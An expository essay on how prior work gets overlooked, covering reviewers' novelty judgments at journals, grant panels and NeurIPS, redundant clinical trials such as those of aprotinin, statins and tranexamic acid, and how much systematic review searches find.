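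Swanson's fish oil hypothesis was only implied by papers that nobody had combined, so it was not a rediscovery like the trapezoidal rule, which was already in print in full. But the same separation between fields can hide both implied and published ideas. A reader who starts with papers on Raynaud's and follows their references will not reach fish oil if no paper makes the link.

Swanson connected the two subjects by looking for what they had in common. A searcher can start with one literature, list the mechanisms it describes, such as blood thickness, and search for each mechanism without the name of the disease. For Tai's paper, this would have meant dropping "glucose" and "metabolic" and searching for ways to find the area under a curve from a few points.

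### How much one case can prove

Tai's paper shows that a result found in calculus textbooks can pass peer review as new, but a single case can't establish how often this happens. The paper is famous because the repetition is so easy to recognise, which makes it unlikely to be typical of the rediscoveries that reviewers miss. To estimate a rate, researchers would need to take a random sample of papers that propose new methods and ask specialists from other fields to check whether the methods already existed.

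It is also unclear what went wrong in review, because the referees' reports are not public. A referee may have recognised the rule and recommended the paper anyway, as a useful explanation for clinicians. If so, the failure was that the rule was mislabelled, and a referee who knew more mathematics would have helped only by insisting on the usual name.

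## How grant, journal and conference reviewers score novelty

Some funders, journals and conferences have let researchers study how their reviewers assess new work. A *novelty judgment* is an opinion of how new a piece of work is. It may or may not be based on a search for prior art, and reviewers rarely have to say whether they searched. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reprints the 2021 review form of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Reviewers had to comment on originality and report the hours they had spent, but the form had no field for searches. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and could choose 3, "fairly confident", while accepting that they might not know some of the related work.

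If most novelty judgments are formed this way, they may not depend much on whether prior art exists.

### Two kinds of error

A reviewer can fail to notice that an idea is old, or wrongly reject a new one as already known. Peters and Ceci could observe only the first error, because every manuscript they sent out had already been published. The second error is harder to study because no search can prove that an idea is new, which leaves researchers without a sample of work known to be new on which to test reviewers.

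The second error, calling new work old, also affects how far an author or editor should trust a "not novel" verdict. Nobody knows how often reviewers make it, but suppose that 100 of 1,000 submissions repeat published work and reviewers recognise 25 of them. If reviewers also wrongly call 5% of the 900 new papers old, they add 45 wrong verdicts, and only 25 of their 70 "not novel" verdicts (36%) are right. If the error rate is 1%, 74% are right.

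A reviewer can remove most of the doubt by naming the earlier work, which the editor can then read. In its guidance, *ReviewMap* (2026), a study of review comments, classes "The novelty is limited" as unsupported. Its example of a supported comment cites an existing method for the same problem.

A claim that a paper is novel is easier to support than a claim that it is not. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, checks novelty claims against retrieved papers. A "not novel" claim gets full marks only if the search finds a specific paper that anticipates the work, while a "novel" claim gains support if nothing similar turns up, even though the search may have missed earlier work. Human reviewers called the contribution novel in 62% of the novelty claims that the benchmark examined.

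### Medical proposals assigned at random

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) describe an experiment they ran in a real grant competition at a US medical school. The school invited short proposals for research on endocrine (hormone-related) disease and received 150. The team recruited 142 of the school's researchers as evaluators, some from outside the field, and gave each 15 randomly chosen proposals. Applicants and evaluators did not know one another's identities, and the evaluators worked alone.

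This produced 2,130 scores from 1 to 10. The evaluators scored the proposals' likely impact on "disease care, patients, or research" and were not asked to rate their novelty. The experiment therefore tests whether a proposal's novelty affects its score, not whether reviewers can recognise novelty.

To measure novelty, the team used Medical Subject Headings, the standard vocabulary for indexing articles in PubMed. A trained librarian assigned terms to each proposal, about 12 on average. For each proposal, the team then calculated the share of possible pairs of terms that had never appeared together on a PubMed article. Twelve terms make 66 pairs, so if ten of those were new, the share would be 15%. The team ranked the proposals by this share. They measured an evaluator's closeness to a proposal by comparing its terms with those on the evaluator's own papers.

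The evaluators whose expertise was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than the most distant evaluators did. Because the team assigned proposals at random, this is good evidence that closeness itself lowered the scores. Boudreau and colleagues think experts gave lower scores because they notice more flaws. Experts might also give lower scores because they know more of the prior art, but then we would expect them to be hardest on the least novel proposals. The team found no significant sign of this, though their estimate was too imprecise to rule it out.

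After adjusting for other differences, Boudreau and colleagues estimated that the most novel grant proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel. Most of this gap came from the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the least novel proposals, scores rose with novelty.

This second result is less secure, because nobody can assign novelty at random. The team had the necessary background data only for applicants from the university, which left 689 scores. At about 14 evaluators per proposal, those scores cover roughly 49 proposals, which is few for a model that adjusts for individual keywords, the applicant's publication record and several features of the text. Without these adjustments, the correlation between novelty and score was only −0.03. Boudreau and colleagues also accept that very novel projects may be worse bets on average.

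Even if evaluators did undervalue novel proposals, they may have thought them implausible rather than old. The experiment can't show whether evaluators missed prior work or saw it where there was none, because nobody checked whether the proposed research had already been done.

### Acceptance at 49 journals

Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, found the opposite pattern in journals. They analysed 27,323 manuscripts submitted to the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and to 47 physics journals. Their measure of novelty came from Uzzi and colleagues (2013), who treated a paper as a combination of the journals in its reference list. The method gives each pair of journals a score:

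**z = (observed − expected) / standard deviation**

The observed number is how often papers published that year cited the two journals together. To find the expected number, a computer shuffles the citations at random ten times and averages the results. Each shuffle preserves how many citations each journal gives and receives. The standard deviation measures how much the ten results vary. If papers cited two journals together 20 times, and the shuffled versions averaged 50 with a standard deviation of 10, *z* would be −3, which indicates an unusual pairing.

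A paper has one such score for every pair of journals it cites. Its novelty is the 10th-percentile score, which reflects its more unusual pairs, and its conventionality is the median score. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) used a stricter version that counts only pairs of journals no earlier paper had cited together and gives more weight to pairs that are further apart. They found that papers with these new pairs tended to appear in less prestigious journals and to gain citations late.

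In the journal data, the most novel fifth of manuscripts were accepted 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, against an average acceptance rate of 32%. Editors were responsible for most of the difference. They sent the most novel manuscripts out for review 5.6 points more often, and accepted them 7 points more often than manuscripts that reviewers had liked equally well. At *Cell*, this gap in acceptance between equally liked manuscripts was 18 points. Reviewers' recommendations had little connection with novelty overall, although reviewers at the physics journals somewhat favoured it.

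Conventionality helped even more. The most conventional fifth of manuscripts had an acceptance rate almost 20 percentage points higher than the least conventional fifth, so the manuscripts most likely to be accepted combined a familiar set of references with a few unusual pairings.

Teplitskiy and colleagues calculated novelty from published reference lists, so they had to leave out most rejected manuscripts that never appeared elsewhere. About half of *Cell*'s rejections are missing, and the physics analysis covers 6,785 of 44,350 submissions. If a journal rejected a manuscript because someone had already published the result, and the author gave up on publishing it, the manuscript would not be in the sample.

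### Why the two studies disagree

Teplitskiy and colleagues favour an explanation from a model by Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom. Reviewers initially doubt a surprising idea. Results in a paper can address those doubts, but a grant applicant doesn't have results yet. Fair-minded reviewers who like surprising findings could therefore reject a novel proposal and later welcome the paper.

The results may also differ because novel ideas are weaker on average at the proposal stage, before authors have dropped the ones that fail. The two teams also measured novelty differently, and the journals' preference for it came mostly from editors, who had no counterpart in the grant experiment. The journal reviewers were close to neutral, so they differed less from the grant reviewers than the headline results suggest.

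### Why unusual combinations cannot reveal a rediscovery

An author who rediscovers a result does not cite the original, so it is missing from the reference list that the measure uses. If two papers prove the same theorem 20 years apart, and the first cites only mathematics journals while the second also cites ecology journals, the second would probably get the higher novelty score, even though its result is not new.

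Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, start from the principle that a paper is new only relative to some body of earlier work. Adding an exact copy of the paper to that body should therefore lower the paper's novelty score. With the journal-pair measure, the copy would raise each pair's count by only one, which for most pairs would hardly change the score.

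Scoring novelty by new pairs of subject terms works slightly better, because it involves comparing a proposal's content with the literature. An exact repeat of an indexed study should contain no new pairs, but most new experiments on a familiar topic contain none either. Once PubMed had indexed the first trial of fish oil for Raynaud's syndrome, a needless repeat could have received the same score as a trial answering a new question about the same treatment.

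Combination measures may not match authors' own views of whether their work is new. In *State of the Art of Novelty Indicators*, Shibayama, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers about 2,226 of their papers, asking whether each contained something "not previously reported". A one-standard-deviation rise in the Uzzi measure multiplied the odds of a yes by only 1.06, which is not statistically significant. A measure of how much a paper's text differs from that of earlier papers did better, at 1.33. Only 9.3% of those invited took part. Like the measures, the survey can miss rediscoveries, because an author who has unknowingly repeated a result will still answer yes.

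### Two committees for the same paper

NeurIPS has twice tested its reviewers by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as programme chairs in 2014 and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer and colleagues ran the second in 2021 without telling the committees.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
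| Papers compared | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Expected if committees had chosen at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

The NeurIPS committees did better than chance, but a different set of reviewers would have changed about half of the list of accepted papers. In 2021, the two committees reached opposite decisions on 24 papers, each unanimously. Other conferences probably have the same problem. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimated from public scores that two committees would have disagreed on 20–25% of papers at ICLR, another machine learning conference, between 2017 and 2025.

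These figures cover whole decisions, and novelty is only one part of a decision. After the 2021 decisions, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed senior reviewers what the other committee had written about papers the two committees had disagreed on, and received comments on 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of responses, the reviewer said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. But in some cases one committee had found a serious problem, such as close prior work, that the other had missed. There is no separate count of those cases.

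This is the only direct evidence in either experiment of reviewers overlooking an earlier paper. It is incomplete, because two committees that both overlook an earlier paper will appear to agree. Cortes and Lawrence point out that consistent decisions need not be correct, since two committees that both chose papers by the number of references would agree perfectly. The experiments also can't show how many new papers reviewers dismissed as old, because nobody checked the reviewers' claims about prior art.

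Cortes and Lawrence also estimated how much of a score reflects the individual reviewer. They modelled each score as the sum of the paper's quality as all reviewers see it (variance 1.28), the reviewer's general leniency (0.24) and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper (1.27). After adjusting for leniency, about half of the remaining variation in scores was personal opinion. They name novelty as an example of a subjective criterion, in contrast to rigour. *Discovery Stack Pilot demonstrates the feasibility and outcomes* (Krummel, 2026) similarly reports that, in a pilot with 162 reviews, reviewers agreed more about a manuscript's quality than about its impact.

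Conferences usually handle differences of opinion by combining several reviews, which is sensible for matters of taste but can go wrong for prior art. If two reviewers give a paper 8 out of 10 and a third gives it 2 because the result is already in print, the average is 6, which meant "marginally above the acceptance threshold" on the 2021 NeurIPS scale. But if the third reviewer is right, the result isn't new, whatever scores the other two gave. Discussion among the reviewers can correct this if the third reviewer names the earlier paper and someone reads it.

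### Agreement about novelty itself

Few studies isolate reviewers' agreement on novelty. *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) reports an analysis of 98 research ideas that several experts had rated for novelty from 1 to 10. Pairs of experts gave the same score 19.6% of the time and came within one point of each other 49.1% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.24.

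For comparison, *PRAIB* (2026) reports alphas of 0.18 to 0.26 for overall ratings at NeurIPS and 0.32 to 0.37 at ICLR. Experts seem to agree about novelty about as poorly as they agree about papers in general, although rating a short idea differs from reviewing a paper. Two experts may know the same earlier work but disagree about how much an idea must differ from it to count as new, so low agreement does not necessarily mean that anyone missed prior art.

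Reviewers who agree on a novelty score may be agreeing about something other than novelty. In 2022 and 2023, ICLR asked its reviewers for separate ratings of "technical" and "empirical" novelty and significance. Liu and Zhai took the 100 highest-rated and 100 lowest-rated papers on each scale, using only papers on which the reviewers largely agreed. High ratings matched acceptance and low ratings matched rejection for 93.5% of papers on the technical scale and 97% on the empirical one. Some overlap was inevitable, because Liu and Zhai chose extreme cases and each rating combined novelty with significance.

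A further test suggests that prior art had little to do with the reviewers' scores. Liu and Zhai ran RAG-Novelty, a program in which a language model reads a paper alongside summaries of related work and rates its novelty. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with the reviewers' technical novelty scores. When they replaced the summaries with ones retrieved for another, randomly chosen paper, the correlation was still 0.68. The model could therefore predict the reviewers' scores without the relevant literature, apart from whatever it remembered from training. Among accepted papers alone, the correlation disappeared. Liu and Zhai conclude that reviewers' novelty scores are closely linked to overall quality. This does not prove that the reviewers ignored earlier work, because weak papers may also be less original.

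The largest set of novelty ratings comes from the Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge, a British-led competition to build tools that predict how experts will rate a paper's novelty. According to *Science Policy Research Unit joint metascience project* (Anajama, 2026), more than 41,000 experts rated 37,480 recent papers from all disciplines. The raters had the full text (Demes, 2026, *Should OpenAlex publish a novelty score?*), but the organisers let them decide what novelty meant. Sarah Otner, who led the project, described the aim as modelling what "noisy, disagreeable humans do". Ben Steyn of the UK Metascience Unit, which co-hosted the competition, saw "some significant consensus" amid the disagreement.

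Other developers have modelled tools on reviewers' written comments, as Afzal, Nakov and colleagues (2025) did in *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"*. If a tool is tested only on whether it agrees with people, missing an earlier paper counts as correct when they missed it too.

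## Clinical trials that overlooked earlier trials

In medicine, researchers can count overlooked work without relying on reviewers' opinions. Many medical questions have a *systematic review*, a study that uses a stated search method to try to find and combine all the evidence on a question. It often includes a meta-analysis, which merges the results of separate trials into one estimate. The trials in a meta-analysis address the same question, so anyone can sort them by date and check how many of the earlier trials each later report cites.

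Robinson and Goodman (2011), in *A systematic examination of the citation of prior research*, examined whether randomised controlled trials, which assign treatment by chance, cited earlier trials. They took 1,523 trials, published between 1963 and 2004, from 227 meta-analyses published in 2004 that each combined at least four trials. They counted an earlier trial as citable only if it had appeared more than a year before the later one, to allow for publication time.

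| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Median share of earlier trials cited | 21% |
| Median share of earlier participants who were in the cited trials | 24% |
| Median number of earlier trials cited | 2 |
| Reports citing none, when at least five were available | 254 of 1,101 (23%) |
| Reports citing only one, when at least five were available | 257 of 1,101 (23%) |

The 21% figure overstates the problem for judging novelty, because one earlier trial is enough to show that a question is not new. When at least five earlier trials were available, 77% of reports cited at least one. The low share matters more for judging the treatment, since two trials out of ten can easily give the wrong answer. Robinson compared leaving out earlier trials to hearing one witness in a criminal trial and ignoring the other 12, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Johns Hopkins Study Finds Majority of Clinical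 Trials Ignore Relevant Research* (2011).

Some authors also said that their trial was the first of its kind. Science News' *Citation amnesia*, a report from the 2009 conference where Robinson and Goodman presented early results, says that they looked for such claims in 30 papers. They found four among the 15 papers that cited the smallest share of earlier trials and one among the 15 that cited the largest. All five claims were false. With samples this small, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven in the same direction about one time in six.

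These counts depend on the meta-analyses, whose searches may have missed trials. The meta-analyses may also have grouped trials more broadly than the original investigators would have. An investigator testing a drug in children, for example, might not think a trial in adults had addressed the same question.

### Aprotinin and cumulative meta-analysis

Repeating a trial is often useful, because the first trials of a treatment tend to be too small to settle anything. Researchers can estimate when further trials stopped being useful with a *cumulative meta-analysis*. They put the trials in order of publication and recalculate the combined result after each one. A common method gives more weight to more precise trials:

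**combined effect = Σ(wᵢ × yᵢ) / Σwᵢ, where wᵢ = 1/sᵢ²**

Here *yᵢ* is the effect found in trial *i* and *sᵢ* is its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. The standard error of the combined effect is 1/√Σwᵢ, which shrinks with each added trial.

In an invented example, a drug halves the odds of needing a blood transfusion, and every trial finds an odds ratio of exactly 0.5, with a standard error of 0.6 for the log odds ratio. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no effect.

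| Trials so far | Combined odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.15 to 1.62 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.28 to 0.90 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.37 to 0.67 |
| 64 | 0.50 | 0.43 to 0.58 |

After one trial, the drug might still be useless or harmful. After four, the interval excludes 1. The last 48 trials make the estimate more precise but would probably not change anyone's treatment.

In 2005 Dean Fergusson and colleagues published a cumulative meta-analysis of 64 trials, conducted between 1987 and 2002, of aprotinin, a drug that reduces bleeding during heart surgery. The combined odds ratio for needing a transfusion had settled at 0.25 by the twelfth trial, in June 1992. If half of untreated patients needed a transfusion, this would mean that a fifth of treated patients did. The next 52 trials hardly changed the estimate.

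Reports of the aprotinin trials cited a median of 20% of the earlier trials. Testing Treatments' *Aprotinin*, which retells the study for general readers, reports that the share fell from a high of 33% to 10% among the most recent reports. None of the reports cited either of two systematic reviews published in the 1990s. The share could have fallen even if authors were reading as much as before, because there were more earlier trials to cite. Someone who always cites four trials cites 33% of them when there are 12 and 8% when there are 50.

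The study that looks like the most obvious omission was not a properly randomised trial. Only seven of 44 later reports cited it, although it was the largest, with 1,784 patients when the median trial had 64. Its senior author later checked his files and said that it did not meet modern standards for randomisation. The study came out in 1992, so the date at which the estimate settled may partly depend on it. The evidence that aprotinin reduced transfusions was strong regardless of that date, because the upper limit of the confidence interval never rose above 0.65.

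The trials did not settle whether the drug was safe, because they were too small to detect a difference in deaths and few had set out to look for one. In 2008 a larger trial called BART, which Fergusson helped to run, compared aprotinin with two alternative drugs and found about 50% more deaths among patients given aprotinin. Regulators suspended its licence, though Canada lifted the suspension in 2011 and Europe in 2012, as *Aprotinin in high-risk isolated coronary artery bypass graft patients* recounts. Surgeons needed more research on aprotinin after 1992, but not dozens more small trials of whether it reduced transfusions.

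### Statins in mainland China

Needless trials can harm patients in the control group, who go without a treatment already known to work. Jia, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of redundant clinical trials from mainland China evaluating statins*, tried to measure this harm in trials of statins, which lower cholesterol. They found 2,577 trials in mainland China that compared statins with a placebo or no treatment in patients with coronary artery disease.

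In March and April 2007, the Chinese Society of Cardiology published guidelines strongly recommending statins for these patients. Jia and colleagues called a trial redundant if it was still recruiting a year or more later. This cut-off was lenient, since their cumulative meta-analyses showed a clear benefit by 2002 for one group of patients and by 2004 for the others. Even so, 2,045 trials (79%) were redundant, with 101,486 patients in their control groups.

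To estimate the harm, the team compared what happened to each control group with what would have happened at the statin group's rate:

**extra events = control patients × (event rate without statins − event rate with statins)**

The team estimated that there were 3,470 extra events, including 559 deaths and 973 heart attacks. Angina that returned or got worse made up about a third of the total. The estimate covers only the 360 redundant trials that reported such events, and the team did not extrapolate to the rest. When they set the cut-off at five years after the guidelines instead of one, they still counted 1,478 redundant trials and 275 extra deaths.

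The number of deaths is less certain than its confidence interval of 506 to 612 suggests. The 360 trials had 22,380 control patients, followed for less than four months on average, and the estimate implies that 2.5% of them died in that time because they did not receive statins. Such a large effect is surprising because Jia and colleagues expected short trials to understate the benefit of statins. They did not assess the trials for bias, and poor randomisation or selective reporting could have exaggerated the difference. But even if the true number of deaths was much lower, investigators withheld a recommended treatment from about 100,000 people.

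It seems unlikely that most of these investigators missed the earlier evidence. Every trial published before the guidelines concluded that statins were beneficial and safe, as did 99.8% of all the trials. Jia and colleagues noticed that few redundant reports cited earlier trials or systematic reviews, although they did not count how many did. They blame poor training, but also pressure on doctors to publish, weak ethical review and journals willing to print the results. A better search would not have stopped investigators who ran a trial already knowing the answer.

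Researchers elsewhere could genuinely overlook the statin trials, because 2,560 of the 2,577 were published in Chinese. A search limited to English-language journals would have found at most 17.

*Assessment of redundant randomized clinical trials* (2023), a follow-up on treatments for severe heart attacks, found a similar pattern. Of 983 eligible trials in mainland China, 775 (79%) were redundant. Only five trials in the United States were eligible, too few for a useful comparison.

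### Whether uncited means unknown

Robinson and Goodman could not tell why authors had left out earlier trials. Kent Anderson, a former medical publisher, argued on The Scholarly Kitchen (2011) that the reason might be stylistic, since authors customarily mention only a few predecessors. They may have reviewed the evidence thoroughly in a funding application that nobody outside the funder reads. Journals also limit references, and the one that published Robinson and Goodman's paper capped them at 75. Robinson and Goodman had already argued that page limits could hardly force anyone down to two citations.

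Their own data give Anderson's explanation some support. The median number of trials cited stayed at two however many were available. If authors had been citing the trials an incomplete search found, the median should have risen with the number available, so a constant median looks more like the result of custom. The average did rise, from 1.5 for trials published before 2000 to 2.4 for later ones, possibly because searching became easier.

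Trial protocols are a better test than journal articles because investigators write them before the trial and have more room for references. For *Completeness of clinical evidence citation in trial protocols* (2022), Sheng, Feldhake and colleagues took a random sample from a US trial registry and searched for earlier trials of the same treatment for the same condition. They ran each search as though the protocol were still being written. In an article for The Scientist, they report that 22% of the protocols known to repeat a similar trial did not cite it. Of 22 protocols that could have cited at least four earlier trials, 13 cited half or fewer. Space limits in journals can't explain these omissions, but the investigators may have known about the trials they didn't cite.

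Authors may also leave out results they dislike, but this is hard to prove from citations alone. James Lind Library's *Citation bias* describes a set of trials in which authors were twice as likely to cite unsupportive results as supportive ones. All seven pre-1980 trials in adults were supportive and six of the seven later ones were not, so the authors may have simply preferred recent papers.

Regulators may also have required some of the trials. Companies sometimes have to test their own product before they can sell it, even when similar products have already been shown to work. This could account for some of the aprotinin trials, but the United States approved the drug in 1993 and trials continued until 2002. It explains the Chinese statin trials even less well. Only 85 of the 2,045 redundant reports named a funder, and 74 of those 85 trials had government money.

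The best evidence on what investigators knew comes from trials of tranexamic acid, another drug that reduces surgical bleeding. For *Exploring redundant research into the effect of tranexamic acid on surgical bleeding*, Ker and Roberts (2015) read 118 trial reports to find out why the investigators had run another trial.

| Reason given in the report | Share of trials |
|---|---|
| To see whether the effect applied to other patients or operations | 60% |
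| To answer a different question, usually about dose or timing | 26% |
| To confirm earlier results | 4% |
| Apparently unaware of earlier research | 4% |
| Unclear | 3–4% |

Of the 110 reports published when a systematic review was available, 68 (62%) cited one. New trials became more frequent as the evidence that the drug worked grew stronger. Ker and Roberts concluded that ignorance of earlier work was a minor cause of these redundant trials. They also mentioned an anaesthetic treatment for which 73% of new trials cited a review that had already settled the question.

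Authors can easily invent a respectable reason for a trial after the fact, and they are unlikely to admit that they needed another publication. But an author who cites a review has at least come across it. The rate of genuine rediscovery for this drug is probably closer to the 4% than to the 38% who cited no review, though investigators who missed a relevant trial may have left no sign of it in their report.

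Wanting to test a drug in other patients does not always justify a new trial. Ker and Roberts suggest asking whether there is any biological reason to expect tranexamic acid to work differently in, for example, orthopaedic and urological surgery. They are more critical of trials that compared doses or timings but also included a group given no tranexamic acid. Those investigators knew enough to ask a new question but still withheld an effective drug from that group.

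How many of the trials were redundant depends on the standard of proof. The combined result first became statistically significant after the second trial, in 1993. But checking for significance after every new trial raises the risk of a false positive. *Trial sequential analysis* corrects for this by requiring much stronger evidence while the number of patients is small. By that standard, the evidence became conclusive in March 2001, after 28 trials, and 98 more followed. When Ker and Roberts counted only the 38 high-quality trials, the evidence did not become conclusive until November 2008, and only about 15 came afterwards. An investigator in 2005 could therefore have known about all the earlier trials and reasonably distrusted them.

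### Requirements to review earlier evidence

Robinson argues that investigators should have to do a systematic review before a trial, and that ethics committees should be able to check that they have done it (*Researchers ignore past studies when conducting new ones*). Funders and journals have taken some steps towards this. CONSORT, the standard guideline for reporting trials, recommends that authors cite a systematic review of similar trials or note that there are none. Some journals have required this since 2010. In 2017 an international group of health funders called for funding to go only to research that builds on existing systematic reviews or fills a demonstrated gap.

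Citation of systematic reviews has improved over the same period. *Trends of Randomized Clinical Trials Citing Prior Systematic Reviews, 2007-2021* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2023) examined 4,003 trials that could have cited a relevant review, at least two years old, from Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of health care. The share of trials citing any systematic review rose from 35.5% in 2007–2008 to 71.8% in 2020–2021. The 2007–2008 figure is consistent with an earlier audit, listed in *Justification of research using systematic reviews continues to be inconsistent* (2022), in which nine of 27 trials from early 2007 cited one.

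The journals' rules may have had little to do with the rise. In journals that explicitly required a systematic review, 61% of trials cited one, compared with 56% in journals with no such rule. After adjustment for other factors, the difference was no longer distinguishable from chance. Jia and colleagues suspect that journals don't enforce the requirement. But only 142 trials appeared in journals that had it, too few to rule out an improvement of ten percentage points.

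Citing a review is also weak evidence that the authors used it to decide whether the trial was necessary. *The citation of relevant systematic reviews and randomised trials* (2016) counted only citations of systematic reviews or earlier trials that had informed the trial's design, and found them in 41% of published protocols.

Ethics committees could stop a needless trial before it recruits anyone, but their guidance often doesn't ask for a search for duplicate trials. Prowse, Brazzelli and colleagues (2026), in *Do Funders, Regulators, and Ethics Bodies Support Informative Trials?*, read 37 guidance documents from 13 countries and three multinational organisations. Funders, regulators and ethics bodies all wanted investigators to justify the trial with existing evidence, but the team found advice to search trial databases for duplicates only in funders' documents. They read at most three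 documents per organisation, nearly all in English, so other guidance may include this advice.

There is less evidence on whether redundant trials have become rarer. In *Research Waste in Randomised Control Trials of Spinal Manipulative Therapy* (2026), Elliott, Chamberlain and colleagues applied trial sequential analysis to 60 trials of spinal manipulation for chronic low back pain. By 2004, further trials were unlikely to change the answer on how spinal manipulation compared with other non-surgical treatments in its effect on pain after one month. Another 27 trials with 2,229 participants followed, the latest in 2024. For patients' ability to function, the evidence was sufficient in 2002, and 28 more trials followed.

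These dates are uncertain. Cochrane's scientific committee advises against using trial sequential analysis in primary meta-analyses, although Elliott and colleagues argue that the committee's objections don't apply to a secondary analysis like theirs. They also found that one trial with an implausibly large effect could distort the result. In the comparison with sham manipulation, removing that trial reduced the number of participants needed to settle the question from 1,902 to 316. They did not examine the later trials' citations, so it is unclear whether the investigators had missed the earlier evidence or had read it and wanted another trial anyway.

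## How much specialist searches for systematic reviews find

Counts of overlooked trials rely on systematic reviews for the list of earlier trials, and those reviews also miss some. Their searches are still among the most thorough that people make, and a librarian may spend weeks on one question. The published review should describe the search, so other researchers can study how much it found. An author or peer reviewer who spends an afternoon searching the literature will probably find less.

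### From a question to a list of studies

A systematic review starts with a question precise enough to determine which studies to include. Medical reviewers usually define the population, intervention, comparison and outcome (PICO). A review of fish oil for Raynaud's syndrome might cover adults with Raynaud's (population) who take fish oil (intervention) or a placebo (comparison), and compare how many attacks they have (outcome).

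The searcher then chooses databases and writes a Boolean query, which joins terms with AND, OR and NOT. A simple one would be:

**(Raynaud\* OR "digital vasospasm") AND ("fish oil" OR "omega-3" OR "eicosapentaenoic acid")**

OR joins different names for the same thing, so each added name can raise recall. AND requires both concepts to appear, which improves precision but misses any paper whose database record lacks one of them. The asterisk stands for any ending. A full query would also include the subject headings that indexers attach to articles.

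Reviewers then screen the results by reading the title and abstract of everything the query returned, then the full text of anything promising. Ideally, two people do this separately. Waffenschmidt and colleagues (2019) reviewed four evaluations of screening by one person and found that a lone screener missed a median of 5% of the relevant studies, though the worst result was 58%.

Besides running queries, searchers read the reference lists of papers they have found and use a citation index to find later papers that cite them. They may also ask experts what is missing.

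### Where 495 sources came from

These extra steps can matter more than the query. In *Effectiveness and efficiency of search methods in systematic reviews of complex evidence*, Greenhalgh and Peacock (2005) traced how their team found each of the 495 sources in a review of how new ways of organising services spread through healthcare. The subject covered 13 research traditions. Denyer, who teaches review methods at Cranfield School of Management, reproduces their counts.

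| How the team found the source | Sources | Share of 495 |
|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 126 | 25% |
| Reading through 32 journals by hand | 24 | 5% |
| Following references backwards | 218 | 44% |
| Following citations forwards | 34 | 7% |
| Already knew of it | 85 | 17% |
| Personal contacts | 29 | 6% |
| Chance | 5 | 1% |

The planned search (database queries and the hand search) produced 30% of the sources. Following references in either direction produced 51%, and personal knowledge, contacts and luck produced 24%. The shares add to more than 100% because the team found some sources in more than one way.

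Database searching took about 40 minutes per useful paper, following citations forwards took 15 minutes, and searching journals by hand took nine hours. One of the five chance finds was a major systematic review, which somebody who didn't know about the project passed to a team member in a coffee queue.

Clinical trials are easier to find. Greenhalgh and Peacock cite earlier work on Cochrane reviews of treatments, in which four standard databases covered most good studies and searching 26 more added only 2.4% of trials. A likely reason for the difference is that trials of a drug nearly always name the drug, whereas 13 research traditions may have 13 ways of describing how a new practice spreads.

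The 30% isn't quite a measure of recall, because a better query might have returned some of the papers the team found through references. The figure also comes from a single review. Most of the evidence on these extra methods consists of similar case studies, according to *A comparison of results of empirical studies of supplementary search techniques*. Cochrane's review comparing these methods with database searching was still a protocol in late 2025 (*Supplementary search methods versus bibliographic database searching to identify studies*).

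### Recall by database

The sample for medical databases is much larger. Wichor Bramer, an information specialist at a university hospital in Rotterdam, kept the results of searches he ran for colleagues' systematic reviews. *Optimal database combinations for literature searches in systematic reviews* (Bramer, Rethlefsen and colleagues, 2017) reports which databases had returned each of the studies included in 58 published reviews.

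| Databases searched | Recall | Records to read per included study |
|---|---|---|
| Google Scholar (usually first 200 results) | 34.4% | 17 |
| Web of Science | 68.1% | 41 |
| MEDLINE (the core of PubMed) | 78.8% | 41 |
| Embase | 85.9% | 57 |
| Embase and MEDLINE | 92.8% | 62 |
| Embase, MEDLINE and Google Scholar | 95.9% | 64 |
| All four | 98.3% | 73 |

Searching all four databases instead of Embase alone added 216 studies and 39,736 records, or 184 more records to read for each extra study.

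A search can miss a paper that is in the database. One study from the *Journal of Advanced Nursing* was in both MEDLINE and Embase, but only the Web of Science search returned it, because Web of Science adds its own keywords. Google Scholar may have found papers that the other databases missed because it searches the full text, and some papers mention a topic only there.

The 98.3% figure overstates how much the searches found. Bramer and colleagues calculated it from the 1,746 studies that at least one database search had returned, leaving out 84 that the reviews' authors had found in other ways. With those included, the four databases found 93.8%. Both figures exclude studies that nobody found. This kind of measure, the share of what all the searches found together, is called *relative recall*. Sampson and colleagues (2006) showed that it gives similar results to checking journals by hand,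 which is far slower.

Recall in individual reviews can also be much lower than the average. Embase and MEDLINE together had an average recall of 92.8%, but they found only two-thirds of the studies in one review and reached 95% in fewer than half of the reviews. Bramer and colleagues then looked at which databases 200 other recent reviews had used. They found that only 10% had used Google Scholar, and estimated that 60% had probably missed more than 5% of the relevant studies.

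### Errors in published queries

That estimate is optimistic because it assumes other people write queries as well as Bramer does. Sampson and McGowan (2006), in *Errors in search strategies were identified by type and frequency*, had two librarians check 63 MEDLINE queries from Cochrane reviews. They found at least one error in 90.5%, and an error that could lower recall in 82.5%. The most common error was leaving out a relevant subject heading (44.4% of queries). About a fifth of the queries missed a spelling variant, and nearly as many misused the logical operators.

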